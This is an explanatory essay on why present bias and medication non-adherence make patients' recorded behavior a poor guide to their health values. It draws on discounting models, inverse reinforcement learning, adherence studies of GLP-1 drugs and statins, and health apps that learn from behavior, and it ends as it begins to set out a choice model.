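# Present Bias and Non-Adherence as Limits on Learning Health Values from Behavior

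## Why a patient's behavior can misreport what the patient values

Present bias is the extra weight people give to what happens now, which leads them to make a plan and then drop it when its burdens become immediate. Non-adherence means not starting, not following or not continuing a treatment as agreed with a clinician. Both make it hard for software to learn what patients value from records of what they do, because a dropped plan and a plan the patient never cared about can leave the same record.

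Suppose a patient with high blood pressure and no symptoms agrees with her doctor to take one tablet every morning. She means it, because her father had a stroke and she wants to avoid one. A sensor in the bottle cap records 47 openings in 90 days. She may have forgotten some doses, felt dizzy after taking one, run out of money for the refill, or been put off by a nuisance she faced every morning when the stroke she feared was twenty years away. A system that reads only this log could mistake any of these for placing little value on avoiding a stroke.

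Non-adherence is common. Mann, Möcker and Grosser (2019), in *Adherence to long-term prophylactic treatment*, put average adherence in the long-term treatment of chronic disease at about 50%. For high blood pressure, they cite two reviews, one of which found 45% of patients non-adherent and the other 31%. Studies define and measure adherence differently, so the exact figures are not very reliable. A system that inferred patients' values directly from how often they opened their medication bottles would have to conclude that a very large share of people with chronic illness care little about getting worse.

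### Choices, aims and goals

A revealed choice, such as skipping a tablet, is what a person does when the moment comes, as recorded in the data. A stated aim is what a person says they want for their health when asked, for example by a doctor. A reflective goal is what they would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. The stated aim is evidence of the reflective goal, but it can be poor evidence because patients sometimes tell doctors what they think doctors want to hear.

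Economists use a standard similar to the reflective goal. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) judge most situations from a "long-run perspective", meaning what you would wish now about your own future behavior if you were fully informed. They admit that comparing a person's welfare under different behaviors is problematic in principle, because their model assumes that the person's preferences at different times disagree. A change in behavior can therefore fit what someone wants on Sunday, when they make a plan, but conflict with what they want on Monday, when they have to carry it out.

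A reward model is the part of an AI system that estimates how much a person values outcomes or actions. Engineers can write one by hand or fit it to data. One way to fit it is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers the rewards a person pursues from the sequence of actions they take. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) explains that the algorithm also needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how people's rewards lead to their actions. The algorithm uses this model to find rewards that would have produced the recorded actions. A common behavioral model assumes that people pick better actions more often, with some random error.

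A program that only has to imitate someone can do well with a wrong reward model, provided it gets the actions right, but a program meant to find out what someone wants cannot. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what the person values. More data of the same kind may not help. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount the future in a present-biased way, even unlimited data of a given kind generally cannot identify a single explanation of their behavior.

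### How people weigh sooner against later

Discounting the future means giving a later reward or burden less weight than an immediate one. Researchers in this field mostly use three formulas to describe it.

Exponential discounting gives an outcome $t$ periods away the weight $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further period of delay shrinks the weight by the same factor. Hyperbolic discounting uses $1/(1+kt)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience; the weight drops steeply at first and then levels off. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or the beta-delta model, keeps the exponential formula and multiplies everything that is not happening now by a further factor $\beta$:

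$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

Here $u_t$ is how good or bad period $t$ is in itself, and $U_t$ is the value of the whole stream as the person sees it in period $t$. A present-biased person has $\beta$ below 1, and when $\beta = 1$ the formula is exponential discounting. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits the model to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997.

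| Discounting | Now | 1 period away | 2 periods | 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.6, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Only exponential discounting guarantees that a person will keep to a plan when nothing unexpected happens. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed this with the example of a person who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. In 1957, the person will keep to the plan only if 1958 still matters as much relative to 1957 as it did in 1956. This is true of the exponential discounter in the table, for whom 1958 counts 0.9 times as much as 1957 whether the year is 1956 or 1957. For the hyperbolic discounter, 1958 counts two thirds as much as 1957 in 1956 (0.33 against 0.50), but only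 half as much once 1957 arrives. For the beta-delta discounter, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.54. The hyperbolic and beta-delta discounters will therefore both spend more in 1957 than they planned.

Suppose one extra period of delay multiplies the weight on a reward by $r$ when both dates are far off, and by a smaller number $s$ when the earlier date is today. Now let the person choose between 1 unit at the earlier date and $x$ units one period later, where $x$ is between $1/r$ and $1/s$. While both dates are far off, $xr$ is more than 1, so the person plans to wait. When the earlier date arrives, $xs$ is less than 1, so the person takes the single unit. (If $s$ is the larger number, the reversal runs the other way.) Such an offer exists whenever the two factors differ, so a person who never reverses must discount every period by the same factor $\delta$, which makes the weight at delay $t$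 equal to $\delta^t$. Strotz reached the same condition by calculus and called it the "harmony case".

The condition concerns how far a date is from the present, not whether the date itself is special. In Strotz's example, a person can consistently value champagne on a birthday highly, however far away the birthday is. Similarly, a patient who decides in January to skip her water tablets on the day of a June wedding, and then does so, has kept to her plan, though the bottle log still shows a missed dose.

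O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the reversal with a thought experiment. On February 1, nearly everyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 comes, most people are apt to put it off. The beta-delta model produces this pattern with $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$. In February, the two options feel like 5.6 and 6.4 hours of unpleasantness, so people prefer the earlier date. On April 1, they feel like 7 and 6.4 hours, so people prefer the later date.

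Mann and colleagues apply the model to a patient who has no symptoms and accepts preventive treatment. Let $c$ be the burden of taking the treatment (time, side effects, distress), $\Delta p$ the amount by which it raises the chance of staying healthy, and $\Delta u$ how much better the patient thinks it is to be healthy than sick. When the patient agrees to the treatment, burden and benefit both lie in the future, so $\beta$ multiplies both and cancels. She intends to take it if

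$$c \le \delta\,\Delta p\,\Delta u.$$

On the day, the burden is immediate and only the benefit shrinks, so she takes it if

$$c \le \beta\,\delta\,\Delta p\,\Delta u.$$

Suppose the right-hand side of the first condition is 10 and $\beta$ is 0.6. Then every patient whose burden is between 6 and 10 sincerely intends to take the medicine but then skips it.

Mann and colleagues go further and treat the gap between agreement and later behavior as a sign of time-inconsistency. That seems hasty even in their own model, where patients learn how heavy their burden is only after they have accepted the treatment. A patient with no present bias ($\beta = 1$) can therefore agree, find that the burden is 12, and stop for good reason. In this model, a skipped dose shows only that $c$ was greater than $\beta\delta\,\Delta p\,\Delta u$. The patient may care little about being sick, which would be a fact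 about her values, but she may equally doubt that the drug works, suffer from side effects, or be present-biased.

### Three records from the same rewards

In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person first chooses between buying a gym membership and going home. After buying the membership, the person chooses between exercising and going home, and exercising leads to a later benefit. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefit 30 and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of $1/(1+t)$.

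Seen from the start, buying is immediate, exercising is one step away and the benefit is two steps away. The whole plan is worth

$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = +1,$$

which beats going home. At the gym door the membership fee is in the past, exercising is immediate and the benefit is one step away:

$$-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1.$$

Now going home is better. The person has learned nothing new between the two calculations, and the rewards are what they were.

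What the person does next depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute person sticks to their initial preferences, so they buy the membership and exercise. A naive person is unaware of their future present bias, so they buy the membership expecting to use it, then go home when they reach the door. A sophisticated person is fully aware of this bias and never joins, because they foresee that they would go home at the door and would have paid 1 for nothing.

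| Person | What the record shows | How it looks to someone who ignores present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Joined, exercised | Values fitness |
| Naive | Joined, went home | Error, or a liking for memberships |
| Sophisticated | Never joined | Values fitness little, or is very impatient |

An algorithm that assumes exponential discounting has particular trouble fitting the naive record. Joining and leaving is worth −1 at any discount rate, and going straight home is worth 0, so no exponential discounter with these rewards would deliberately join and then leave. The algorithm has to treat the purchase as random or infer a reward for owning a membership. The sophisticated record is arguably more dangerous because the wrong explanation fits it perfectly well.

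Many people presumably fall between the extremes. A partially naive person knows about their present bias but underestimates it. In the beta-delta model with $\delta = 1$ and a true $\beta$ of 0.5, the plan is worth +6 at the start and −1 at the door, so the conflict is the same as before. The person would choose to exercise at the door only if $\beta$ were above 16/30, or about 0.53. Someone who believes their future $\beta$ will be 0.6 therefore joins and then leaves, while someone who believes it will be 0.52 stays at home. The two people want the same things, but a small difference in self-knowledge leads them to behave differently.

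Sophistication can also make people look more interested in their health. O'Donoghue and Rabin study tasks that a person must do exactly once before a deadline, and a check-up is a fair example. Suppose the visit is a burden of 10 on the day, each week of delay adds 1 to the eventual harm, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 1. Going today feels like 10, while going next week feels like 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. A naive patient postpones, expecting to go next week, and makes the same calculation every week until the deadline. A sophisticated patient knows that one postponement leads to another. Three weeks of delay would feel like 0.8 × 13 = 10.4, which is worse than going now, so she waits two weeks at most. She therefore appears to care more about her health than the naive patient does, even though the sophisticated person appears to care least in the gym record.

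O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that most people have something of both types. People who sign up to alcohol clinics or Christmas savings clubs are limiting their own later choices, which makes sense only for someone who expects to be tempted. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. These everyday observations do not measure how common either type is. A record of sticking to a plan is also ambiguous, because it may come from strength of will or from a commitment contract, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalizes their own later choices. Strotz thought it rational to pay for such an arrangement, and thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities kept it from being more common.

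### Health systems that work from behavior

Several kinds of health software already act on records like these, and they differ in what they count as success. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise app built for a trial called ADAPT, which is planned to start in fall 2026. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, its algorithm decides whether to send each of 75 participants a suggestion to be active, and over 36 weeks it learns which decisions earn the most reward. The designers based the reward on a weekly questionnaire about how people feel about being active, rather than on steps, because earlier research links good feelings about exercise to keeping it up. The system treats a blank survey as a sign that the app has become a burden, which the designers describe as a working assumption.

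Other designers reward something closer to the behavior itself. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a low-salt app for people with high blood pressure whose algorithm sends a reminder when the person is likely to open the app within 30 minutes. Opening an app is a revealed choice, but it is weak evidence that the person wants to eat less salt, and even weaker evidence that they want to avoid a stroke.

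A recent diabetes trial used reinforcement learning to tailor text messages, up to one a day, to the medication adherence that electronic pill bottles recorded. The control group received untailored texts. According to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah, last updated in March 2026, the trial finished in December 2025, and its main outcome was the share of correct doses the bottles recorded over six months. This measure makes sense if the patients still want the treatment, but the bottle data can't show whether a patient has lapsed or has decided to stop.

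Conversational assistants now have access to similar records. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that American users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can consider medications, test results, sleep and activity alongside the goals the user shares. Unlike with the trial algorithms, any inference about what the user values happens during a conversation, because OpenAI does not train its foundation models on the connected data. The records can also be out of date, and OpenAI warns that they may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking.

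In one of OpenAI's illustrations, ChatGPT recommends a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner to a user who has missed a workout. The suggestion makes sense if the user meant to exercise but didn't get around to it, but it may be poor advice if they skipped the workout because of a sore knee or no longer want to exercise. A system that makes such suggestions needs a deferral rule for deciding when to follow the user's current choice, when to follow their stated aim, and when to ask.

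## Find out why treatment was missed

The right response to a missed dose depends on why the patient missed it. Someone who forgot may welcome a reminder, but one is useless to someone who couldn't afford the refill and irritating to someone who has decided to stop. Before looking for the reason, a system has to establish what the patient missed, and most health data show that only in part.

### Starting, following and continuing

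Researchers divide adherence into three stages. Starting means taking the first dose, following means keeping to the schedule while on treatment, and continuing means carrying on rather than stopping early. (The technical terms are initiation, implementation and persistence.)

An average adherence rate can hide different patterns of missed treatment. A patient who takes every tablet for four months and then stops has taken about a third of the year's tablets, and so has a patient who takes about one in three all year. The first probably stopped for a reason such as a side effect or a change of mind, while the second is more likely to be forgetting or rationing tablets. Nordenskjöld, Qvarnström and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Adherence to secondary preventive treatment following myocardial infarction* by calculating separate rates for each stage, using data from 116,378 Swedish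 heart-attack patients followed for an average of 5.9 years.

Many studies miss patients who never start a drug, because they count patients only from the day they first collect it. This matters for GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, which reduce appetite and are prescribed for diabetes and weight loss. The review *Adherence and Persistence with GLP-1-Based Therapies* cites a 2025 analysis by the data company IQVIA, in which patients never collected 15% of approved GLP-1 prescriptions. A further 36% of patients stopped after the first fill.

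### What each measure misses

Pharmacy refill records are cheap and cover large populations for years, so most figures on how many patients continue treatment come from them. They show that a patient collected the drug, but not that the patient took it. Researchers must also decide how long a gap counts as stopping. A patient who runs out for 70 days has stopped and restarted under a 60-day limit, but never stopped under a 90-day limit. *Treatment discontinuation among users of GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors* reports that 41.1% of people with type 2 diabetes who had stopped a GLP-1 drug restarted within a year under a 90-day limit. This share fell as the limit got longer.

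Electronic caps record when a patient opens the bottle, which makes them the best of these tools for studying how someone follows a schedule. But a patient can open the bottle without swallowing anything, or take out three days' tablets at once and appear to miss two days. Chapman, Brewer and colleagues (2001) point out in *Value for the Future and Preventive Health Behavior* that patients may also take more of their medicine because they know the cap is recording them.

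Asking patients is the only one of these measures that can provide a reason for missed treatment, but people misremember and may want to please whoever is asking. Counting the remaining pills avoids these problems but is inaccurate when patients lose tablets or keep some in another container. A blood test can confirm that the drug reached the body, but for many drugs it reflects only the last few doses, so a patient who takes tablets just before each clinic visit can look fully adherent.

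These measures can give very different results for the same people. Chapman and colleagues interviewed 195 older Americans who took medicine for high blood pressure, and 77% reported no recent departures from their prescription. Pill counts suggested that patients had taken, on average, only 64% of their prescribed tablets, excluding 19 people who seemed to have taken too many. The correlation between pill counts and self-reports was only 0.15. Patients with better pill counts had slightly worse blood pressure, perhaps because people with more severe disease take their tablets more carefully.

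### How many people stop

The share of people who stop taking GLP-1 drugs differs between groups and studies. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discontinuation and Reinitiation of Dual-Labeled GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Among US Adults*, studied 125,474 people who started between 2018 and 2023. Within a year, 64.8% of those without diabetes and 46.5% of those with type 2 diabetes had stopped. The study counted people as having stopped if they went 60 days without any of the drug on hand. In *Real‐world persistence and dose titration of GLP‐1 receptor agonists*, a British study of people with type 2 diabetes, 41.1% had stopped within a year.

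Patients who started treatment more recently seem to stay on it longer. Marshall, Urick and colleagues, mostly at the pharmacy benefit company Prime Therapeutics, studied 23,025 insured Americans without diabetes who took the weight-loss drugs Wegovy (semaglutide) or Zepbound (tirzepatide). Of those who started in 2021, 33.2% were still on treatment a year later, compared with 62.6% of those who started in 2024. If a system used continuation to measure how much people want to lose weight, its estimate would nearly double between these two groups. Prime attributes most of the rise to the end of drug shortages, according to a release that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas republished.

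*Beyond efficacy*, a September 2026 review by Rabbani, El-Tanani and colleagues, still puts one-year continuation of GLP-1 drugs at about a third for people with obesity but no diabetes. That is close to the rate for people in Prime Therapeutics' data who started in 2021 and well below the rate for those who started in 2024. Prime reported in 2025 that only 8% of people who began a GLP-1 drug for obesity were still taking one three years later.

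Stopping is often temporary. In the American study by Rodriguez and colleagues, 36.3% of people without diabetes and 47.3% of people with it restarted within a year of stopping, and those who had regained more weight were more likely to restart. Someone who stops in March and restarts in October may have wanted the treatment all along or may have changed their mind twice, and the refill record is the same in both cases.

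### Cost and access

Cost is an obstacle to treatment, and a dose missed because of it is weak evidence of how much the patient values health. In a March 2026 survey by the health research organization KFF, 43% of American adults said they had not taken a medicine as prescribed in the past year because of its cost. That figure, from KFF's *Public Opinion on Prescription Drugs and Their Prices* (2026), includes people who bought an over-the-counter drug instead, so not all of them went without treatment. But 27% had left a prescription unfilled, and 19% had skipped doses or cut pills in half.

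The GLP-1 data are consistent with this. Rodriguez and colleagues found that among patients with diabetes, those earning more than $80,000 a year stopped treatment at a rate 28% lower than those earning $30,000 or less. Yet people who pay the full price can be unusually persistent. *12-month weight-loss trajectories and predictors of response to tirzepatide under individualized dosing* reports that 68.3% of 249 patients in Greece who paid for the drug themselves were still taking it after a year. People who could not afford it presumably never started, so they are missing from this figure.

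An experiment can show how much cost matters by removing it. In the MI FREEE trial, Choudhry and colleagues (2011) studied 5,855 insured Americans who had just had a heart attack. They randomly assigned the patients' insurance plans either to make statins, beta-blockers and certain blood-pressure drugs free or to keep the usual charges. With the usual charges, average adherence ranged from 36% to 49%, depending on the drug, and making the drugs free raised it by 4 to 6 percentage points. Charges therefore caused some non-adherence, but most of it remained when the drugs were free. Cost may explain more non-adherence among uninsured people, whom the trial did not include.

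Free drugs did not significantly reduce the trial's main outcome, which combined major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, with procedures to restore blood flow. The rate of first major vascular events alone fell from 12.8 to 11.0 per 100 patients per year. This was a secondary outcome, so the evidence is weaker, but it suggests that a fairly small charge had led some patients to skip drugs that would have helped them.

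Economists usually treat such a response to price as evidence of value. If a patient drops a drug when its price rises to $30 a month, the drug was presumably worth less than $30 a month to them. Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2015), in *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance*, dispute this. They use "behavioral hazard" to mean the misuse of care that comes from mistakes, including present bias, inattention and false beliefs. In their model, a patient takes a treatment if

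$$b + \varepsilon > p,$$

where $b$ is the treatment's true benefit to the patient after subtracting its burdens, $p$ is the price the patient pays and $\varepsilon$ is the mistake. When patients undervalue a treatment, $\varepsilon$ is negative.

Present bias fits easily into this formula. In the model by Mann and colleagues, the later benefit of treatment is $\delta\,\Delta p\,\Delta u$ and its immediate burden is $c$, so

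$$b = \delta\,\Delta p\,\Delta u - c \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon = -(1-\beta)\,\delta\,\Delta p\,\Delta u.$$

Suppose the later benefit is 10, the burden is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.6. The treatment is worth 6 to the patient by their long-run standard, but on the day it feels worth only 2. A charge equivalent to 3 would make them stop, and an observer who ignores present bias would conclude that the treatment was worth less than 3 to them.

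Baicker and colleagues argue that analysts therefore need to know both how many people stop when the price rises and what happens to their health. Using data from a field experiment, they show that ignoring behavioral hazard can make a policy look harmful when it helps patients. A weakness of their approach is that someone has to estimate $b$ separately. An analyst who assumes that patients care about avoiding heart attacks as much as cardiologists do will classify some deliberate refusals as mistakes.

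### Forgetting

A forgotten dose is a lapse that may carry a little information about values, since people probably forget things more easily when they don't care about them. But many people also forget things that matter a great deal to them. If forgetting were the main cause of non-adherence, and reminders were effective against it, reminders should raise adherence substantially.

In most trials, reminder devices have not improved adherence. *Opportunities for improving use of evidence‐based therapy*, a review of treatment for diabetes and heart disease, describes the REMIND trial, which tested a pillbox, a timer cap and a strip of toggles for marking each dose. The participants had been collecting only 30% to 80% of their medicine, so they had room to improve. After 12 months, none of the devices had increased the share of patients with good adherence.

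In the HeartStrong trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,509 patients who had just had a heart attack to usual care or to a program with reminders, electronic pill bottles, lotteries that rewarded adherence, a friend or relative as a support partner, and an adviser who got in touch if they stopped opening the bottles. Over 12 months, patients in the program had their drugs available on 72% of days and the others on 69%, a difference that could be due to chance, according to figures in *Systematic Review of RCTs Assessing the Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions*. Clinical outcomes did not differ significantly either. Under the loosest of three definitions of adherence, the usual-care figure was 81% instead of 69%, so the choice of definition affected measured adherence more than the program did.

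These results make it unlikely that forgetting alone explains most missed treatment, at least among trial participants, who may be more organized than average. They don't show that forgetting is rare, since a patient can ignore a flashing pill bottle, and an alarm may not help if it rings when the tablets are in another room.

HeartStrong's lotteries might also have helped with present bias, because they attached an immediate reward to taking the drug. Mann and colleagues add such a reward to their model. Let $b$ now stand for the size of the reward, and let $p_D$ be the chance of catching someone who claims it without taking the medicine. The patient takes the medicine if

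$$c \le \beta\,\delta\,\Delta p\,\Delta u + p_D\,b.$$

If nobody checks, $p_D$ is zero and the reward changes nothing, because the patient can collect it either way. With reliable checks, the present-biased patient in the earlier example will accept a burden of up to 9 for a reward of 3, compared with 6 for no reward. The reward has the same effect on a patient who has no present bias but sees a later benefit of only 6. A system therefore can't diagnose present bias from a reward's success.

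Digital reminders also create records that a system can misread. Richardson, Vorster and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational mHealth Platform Designed to Support Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence*, tested a WhatsApp chatbot that asked South African patients each day whether they had taken their tablets. At first, WhatsApp's rules prevented the chatbot from messaging anyone who had been silent for more than 24 hours. After the rules changed, the share of patients responding rose by 13 percentage points in a month. Patients also responded slightly more often in the week after receiving free mobile data. Some of the silence came from the messaging rules and the price of data, but a system might easily have mistaken it for a loss of interest in treatment.

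### Side effects and beliefs

A patient who stops treatment because of a side effect may be making a reasonable choice to feel better now and accept a higher risk later. Rodriguez and colleagues found that GLP-1 patients with a moderate or severe stomach or bowel problem stopped at a higher rate than other patients, by 38% among those with diabetes and 19% among those without it. Side effects and cost were the specific reasons doctors recorded most often in clinical notes.

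*Beyond Weight Loss*, another review, compares this with the main trials of semaglutide and tirzepatide for obesity, in which only about 4% to 5% of participants stopped because of stomach or bowel problems. In ordinary care, 46% to 65% of patients stop within a year. Because the second figure includes every reason for stopping, the gap doesn't measure the effect of side effects. But trial staff increase doses carefully and help patients manage nausea, so better care might keep some patients on the drug who would otherwise appear to have rejected it.

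Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a harder case, because the symptoms are real but the drug often doesn't cause them. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports the SAMSON trial, which enrolled 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects and did not intend to restart. Each received 12 bottles to use over a year, one a month in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical dummy tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms daily in an app, from 0 to 100, and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill.

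| Type of month | Average symptom score | Tablet months that patients stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | – |
| Dummy tablets | 15.4 | 17.2% |
| Statin | 16.3 | 21.6% |

The difference between statins and dummy tablets was not statistically significant for either outcome. Howard and colleagues calculated a "nocebo ratio", which is the share of the extra symptoms on statins that also appeared on dummy tablets:

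$$\frac{15.4 - 8.0}{16.3 - 8.0} \approx 0.9.$$

About 90% of the extra symptoms therefore came from taking a tablet, and only about 10% from the statin. The researchers had planned to calculate a ratio for each patient, but some patients had almost no extra symptoms on statins, which made their ratios meaninglessly large. The StatinWISE trial, which gave 200 patients alternating two-month periods of statins and dummy tablets, also found no significant difference in muscle symptoms between the two.

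The timing of the symptoms did not help identify their cause. After patients stopped taking tablets, their symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of occasions with statins and 60% with dummy tablets. A program that compared symptom reports with bottle openings would detect aches that appeared when a patient started the drug and disappeared when they stopped. It would probably attribute the aches to the drug, which would be wrong for most of these patients.

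After the trial, a doctor and a nurse went through each patient's results with them. Six months later, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again. All of them had previously meant to stay off the drugs, though without a comparison group, we can't rule out that some would have restarted anyway. They had refused statins partly because of what they believed caused their symptoms, and many changed their minds after getting better information. The symptoms still hurt, though, and another review, *Statin Therapy and Cardiovascular Prevention*, warns doctors not to dismiss patients' concerns because of findings like these.

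In the health psychologist Robert Horne's necessity-concerns framework, patients weigh how much they think they need a medicine against their worries about what it might do to them. In terms of the model by Mann and colleagues, a patient who doubts the need for a drug believes that $\Delta p$ is small, and a patient who fears harm expects a large $c$. Horne and colleagues (2013) combined 94 studies and found that adherence was higher among patients who saw more need for their medicine and lower among those with more concerns. Most of the studies measured beliefs and adherence at the same time, so some patients may have formed their beliefs to justify what they were already doing.

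A dose missed because of a mistaken belief reflects the patient's values only indirectly. Someone who skips blood-pressure tablets because they feel fine may badly want to avoid a stroke but not realize that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. Information from someone they trust would change this. If they understand the information and still decline, there is a much stronger case for treating the decision as a refusal.

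### Considered refusal

Some patients understand a treatment and could take it, but don't want it. Of the SAMSON participants who did not go back to statins, 18 cited side effects, one thought they were too old, and another had just been diagnosed with a neurodegenerative disease. The last two had reason to care less about a heart attack in ten years' time, but a refill record would not show why they stopped.

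SAMSON participants whose statins were meant to prevent a first heart attack or stroke had an average ten-year risk of 24%. If a statin cut that risk by a quarter, it would prevent a heart attack or stroke in about 6 of every 100 people over ten years. Some people would accept daily muscle aches for that reduction and others wouldn't. It makes no difference to them whether the aches are caused by the statin or by the act of taking a tablet, unless knowing the cause makes the aches go away.

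Patients can also learn from trying a drug. Rodriguez and colleagues found that GLP-1 patients' rate of stopping was about 3% lower for every 1% of their weight they lost, so people who benefited less were more likely to stop. A patient who gives up a drug that isn't helping much may value losing weight as much as ever and want to try something else, so weak will isn't needed to explain the decision.

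A considered refusal is the one cause of missed treatment for which following the patient's current choice is clearly right. A system that investigates should also be able to distinguish it from the other causes, because the patient can usually give a reason, will probably give a similar one next month, and keeps declining after someone has removed the cost or treated the side effect.

### How much present bias explains

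If present bias explains much missed treatment, people who discount the future heavily in other decisions should also take less of their medicine. Researchers have tested this and found surprisingly weak evidence for it.

In the first of three studies, Chapman and colleagues asked 679 university employees to choose between a $70 fine now and a different fine in four months, and between having flu now and having it later. They compared the answers with whether each person had accepted a free flu vaccination. The correlation was 0.12 for the fines and 0.06 for the flu, and together the two measures explained 1.5% of the variation in who got vaccinated.

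In the second study, the older adults with high blood pressure chose between a drug that would slightly reduce chest pain now and one that would reduce it more in six months. The researchers compared this choice, and a similar one about money, with five measures of adherence. Only one of the ten correlations (0.21) was statistically significant, and it disappeared under some other methods of analyzing data from patients who seemed to have taken too many pills.

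In the third study, of people taking cholesterol drugs, 75% of those who preferred immediate relief reported good adherence, compared with 62% of those willing to wait. This is the opposite of the pattern expected from present bias, although the difference could be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that the questions were unreliable. When some of the university employees answered the question about fines again a year later, their two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.39, and for vaccination the figure was 0.61. Noise like this hides real relationships. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

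$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.61}} \approx 0.25.$$

Even after this correction, which is probably too generous because people's preferences can really change in a year, impatience about fines would explain only about 6% of the variation in vaccination. Chapman and colleagues suspect that people don't have a single discount rate that they apply to everything. (They note that the links are more reliable for smoking, alcohol and drugs.)

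A more serious limitation is that questions like these measure impatience in general, and present bias is only one source of it. In *Time Preferences Predict Mortality among HIV-Infected Adults Receiving Antiretroviral Therapy in Kenya* (2015), Thirumurthy, Hayashi and colleagues asked 220 patients whether they would rather have 550 Kenyan shillings now or 1,000 in a year. Suppose one patient has no present bias but discounts the future heavily ($\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$), while another has a strong present bias but otherwise discounts little ($\beta = 0.55$, $\delta = 0.95$). The first values the later payment at 500 shillings and the second at about 523, so both take the 550.

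Telling them apart requires a second question in which both payments are in the future, such as 550 shillings in one year or 1,000 in two. The first patient still prefers the earlier payment, but the second now prefers to wait because $\beta$ applies to both payments and cancels out. Thirumurthy and colleagues did not ask such a question and acknowledge that they did not measure present bias.

After 48 weeks, 9.3% of the impatient patients had died, compared with 3.1% of the others. There was little evidence that this was because the impatient patients took less of their medicine. Electronic caps showed that 42.3% of them and 49.6% of the others had taken at least 90% of their doses, and this difference was not statistically significant. Only 13 patients died, so the difference in death rates is very uncertain. Some patients may also have been seriously ill already and taken the money now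 because they doubted they would be alive in a year. The researchers adjusted for tiredness at the start but had no immune-cell counts, which would have been a better guide to how ill each patient was.

A survey of 357 Korean adults comes closer to the pattern that present bias predicts, in which people intend to take their medicine but don't follow through when the time comes. Suh (2021), in *Verification of a theory of planned behavior model of medication adherence*, found that people who scored higher on a present-bias questionnaire reported slightly worse adherence (a correlation of −0.19), but their scores were almost unrelated to how strongly they intended to take their medicine (0.02). However, the questionnaire included statements such as "I think exercising will have too late of a health effect", which seem to measure beliefs about how quickly treatments work more than the weight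 people give to the present.

Wang and Sloan (2018), in *Present Bias and Health*, reached a stronger conclusion. They fitted a model of decisions over time to the health care choices of people with diabetes, rather than asking people about money. They estimated that these people had substantial present bias and were largely unaware of it, and their simulations suggest that both help to explain why people skip recommended care. But this method infers present bias from the same kind of behavior it is supposed to explain. If the model underestimates how unpleasant or inconvenient the care is, its estimate of present bias may be too high.

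Present bias probably causes some missed treatment, but none of these studies shows how much. A system shouldn't treat it as the default explanation, especially since cost, supply problems and side effects are easier to check and better supported by evidence.

### Matching causes to evidence

Several causes often act together. For example, a present-biased patient may put up with less nausea, and a patient who doubts that a drug works is less willing to pay for it. The table lists signs that suggest each cause, though a single sign is rarely enough to identify it.

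| Cause | What the missed dose expresses | Evidence that would show it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost or access | An obstacle | Unfilled or late refills after a price rise or shortage; the patient resumes when the drug is affordable and available | Lower charges, a cheaper drug, reliable supply |
| Forgetting | A lapse | Scattered misses, often when routines change; the patient is surprised to learn of them; reminders help | Reminders, simpler schedules |
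| Side effects | Often a value, if the patient has judged the burden too high; sometimes an obstacle that better care could remove | Symptoms that the patient reports; comparison with dummy tablets if the cause is in doubt | A different dose or drug, help with symptoms |
| Beliefs about need or harm | A value combined with a belief that may be false | The patient doubts the need for the drug or fears it; the choice changes with trustworthy information | Clear information, a chance to discuss concerns |
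| Considered refusal | A value | An informed patient gives a reason and keeps to it after others have removed the obstacles | New facts or a change in the patient's priorities; otherwise nothing needs to change |
| Present bias | A lapse, by the patient's long-run standard | The patient repeatedly plans to take the drug and drops the plan when the time comes, with no new information and no other cause that fits | Smaller immediate burdens, immediate rewards, commitment contracts |

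## What goes wrong when choices are taken as values

Most systems that learn values from behavior assume that people choose what they value most, plus some random error. If taking a tablet is worth $x$ more to a patient than skipping it, the chance that they take it is

$$P(\text{take}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

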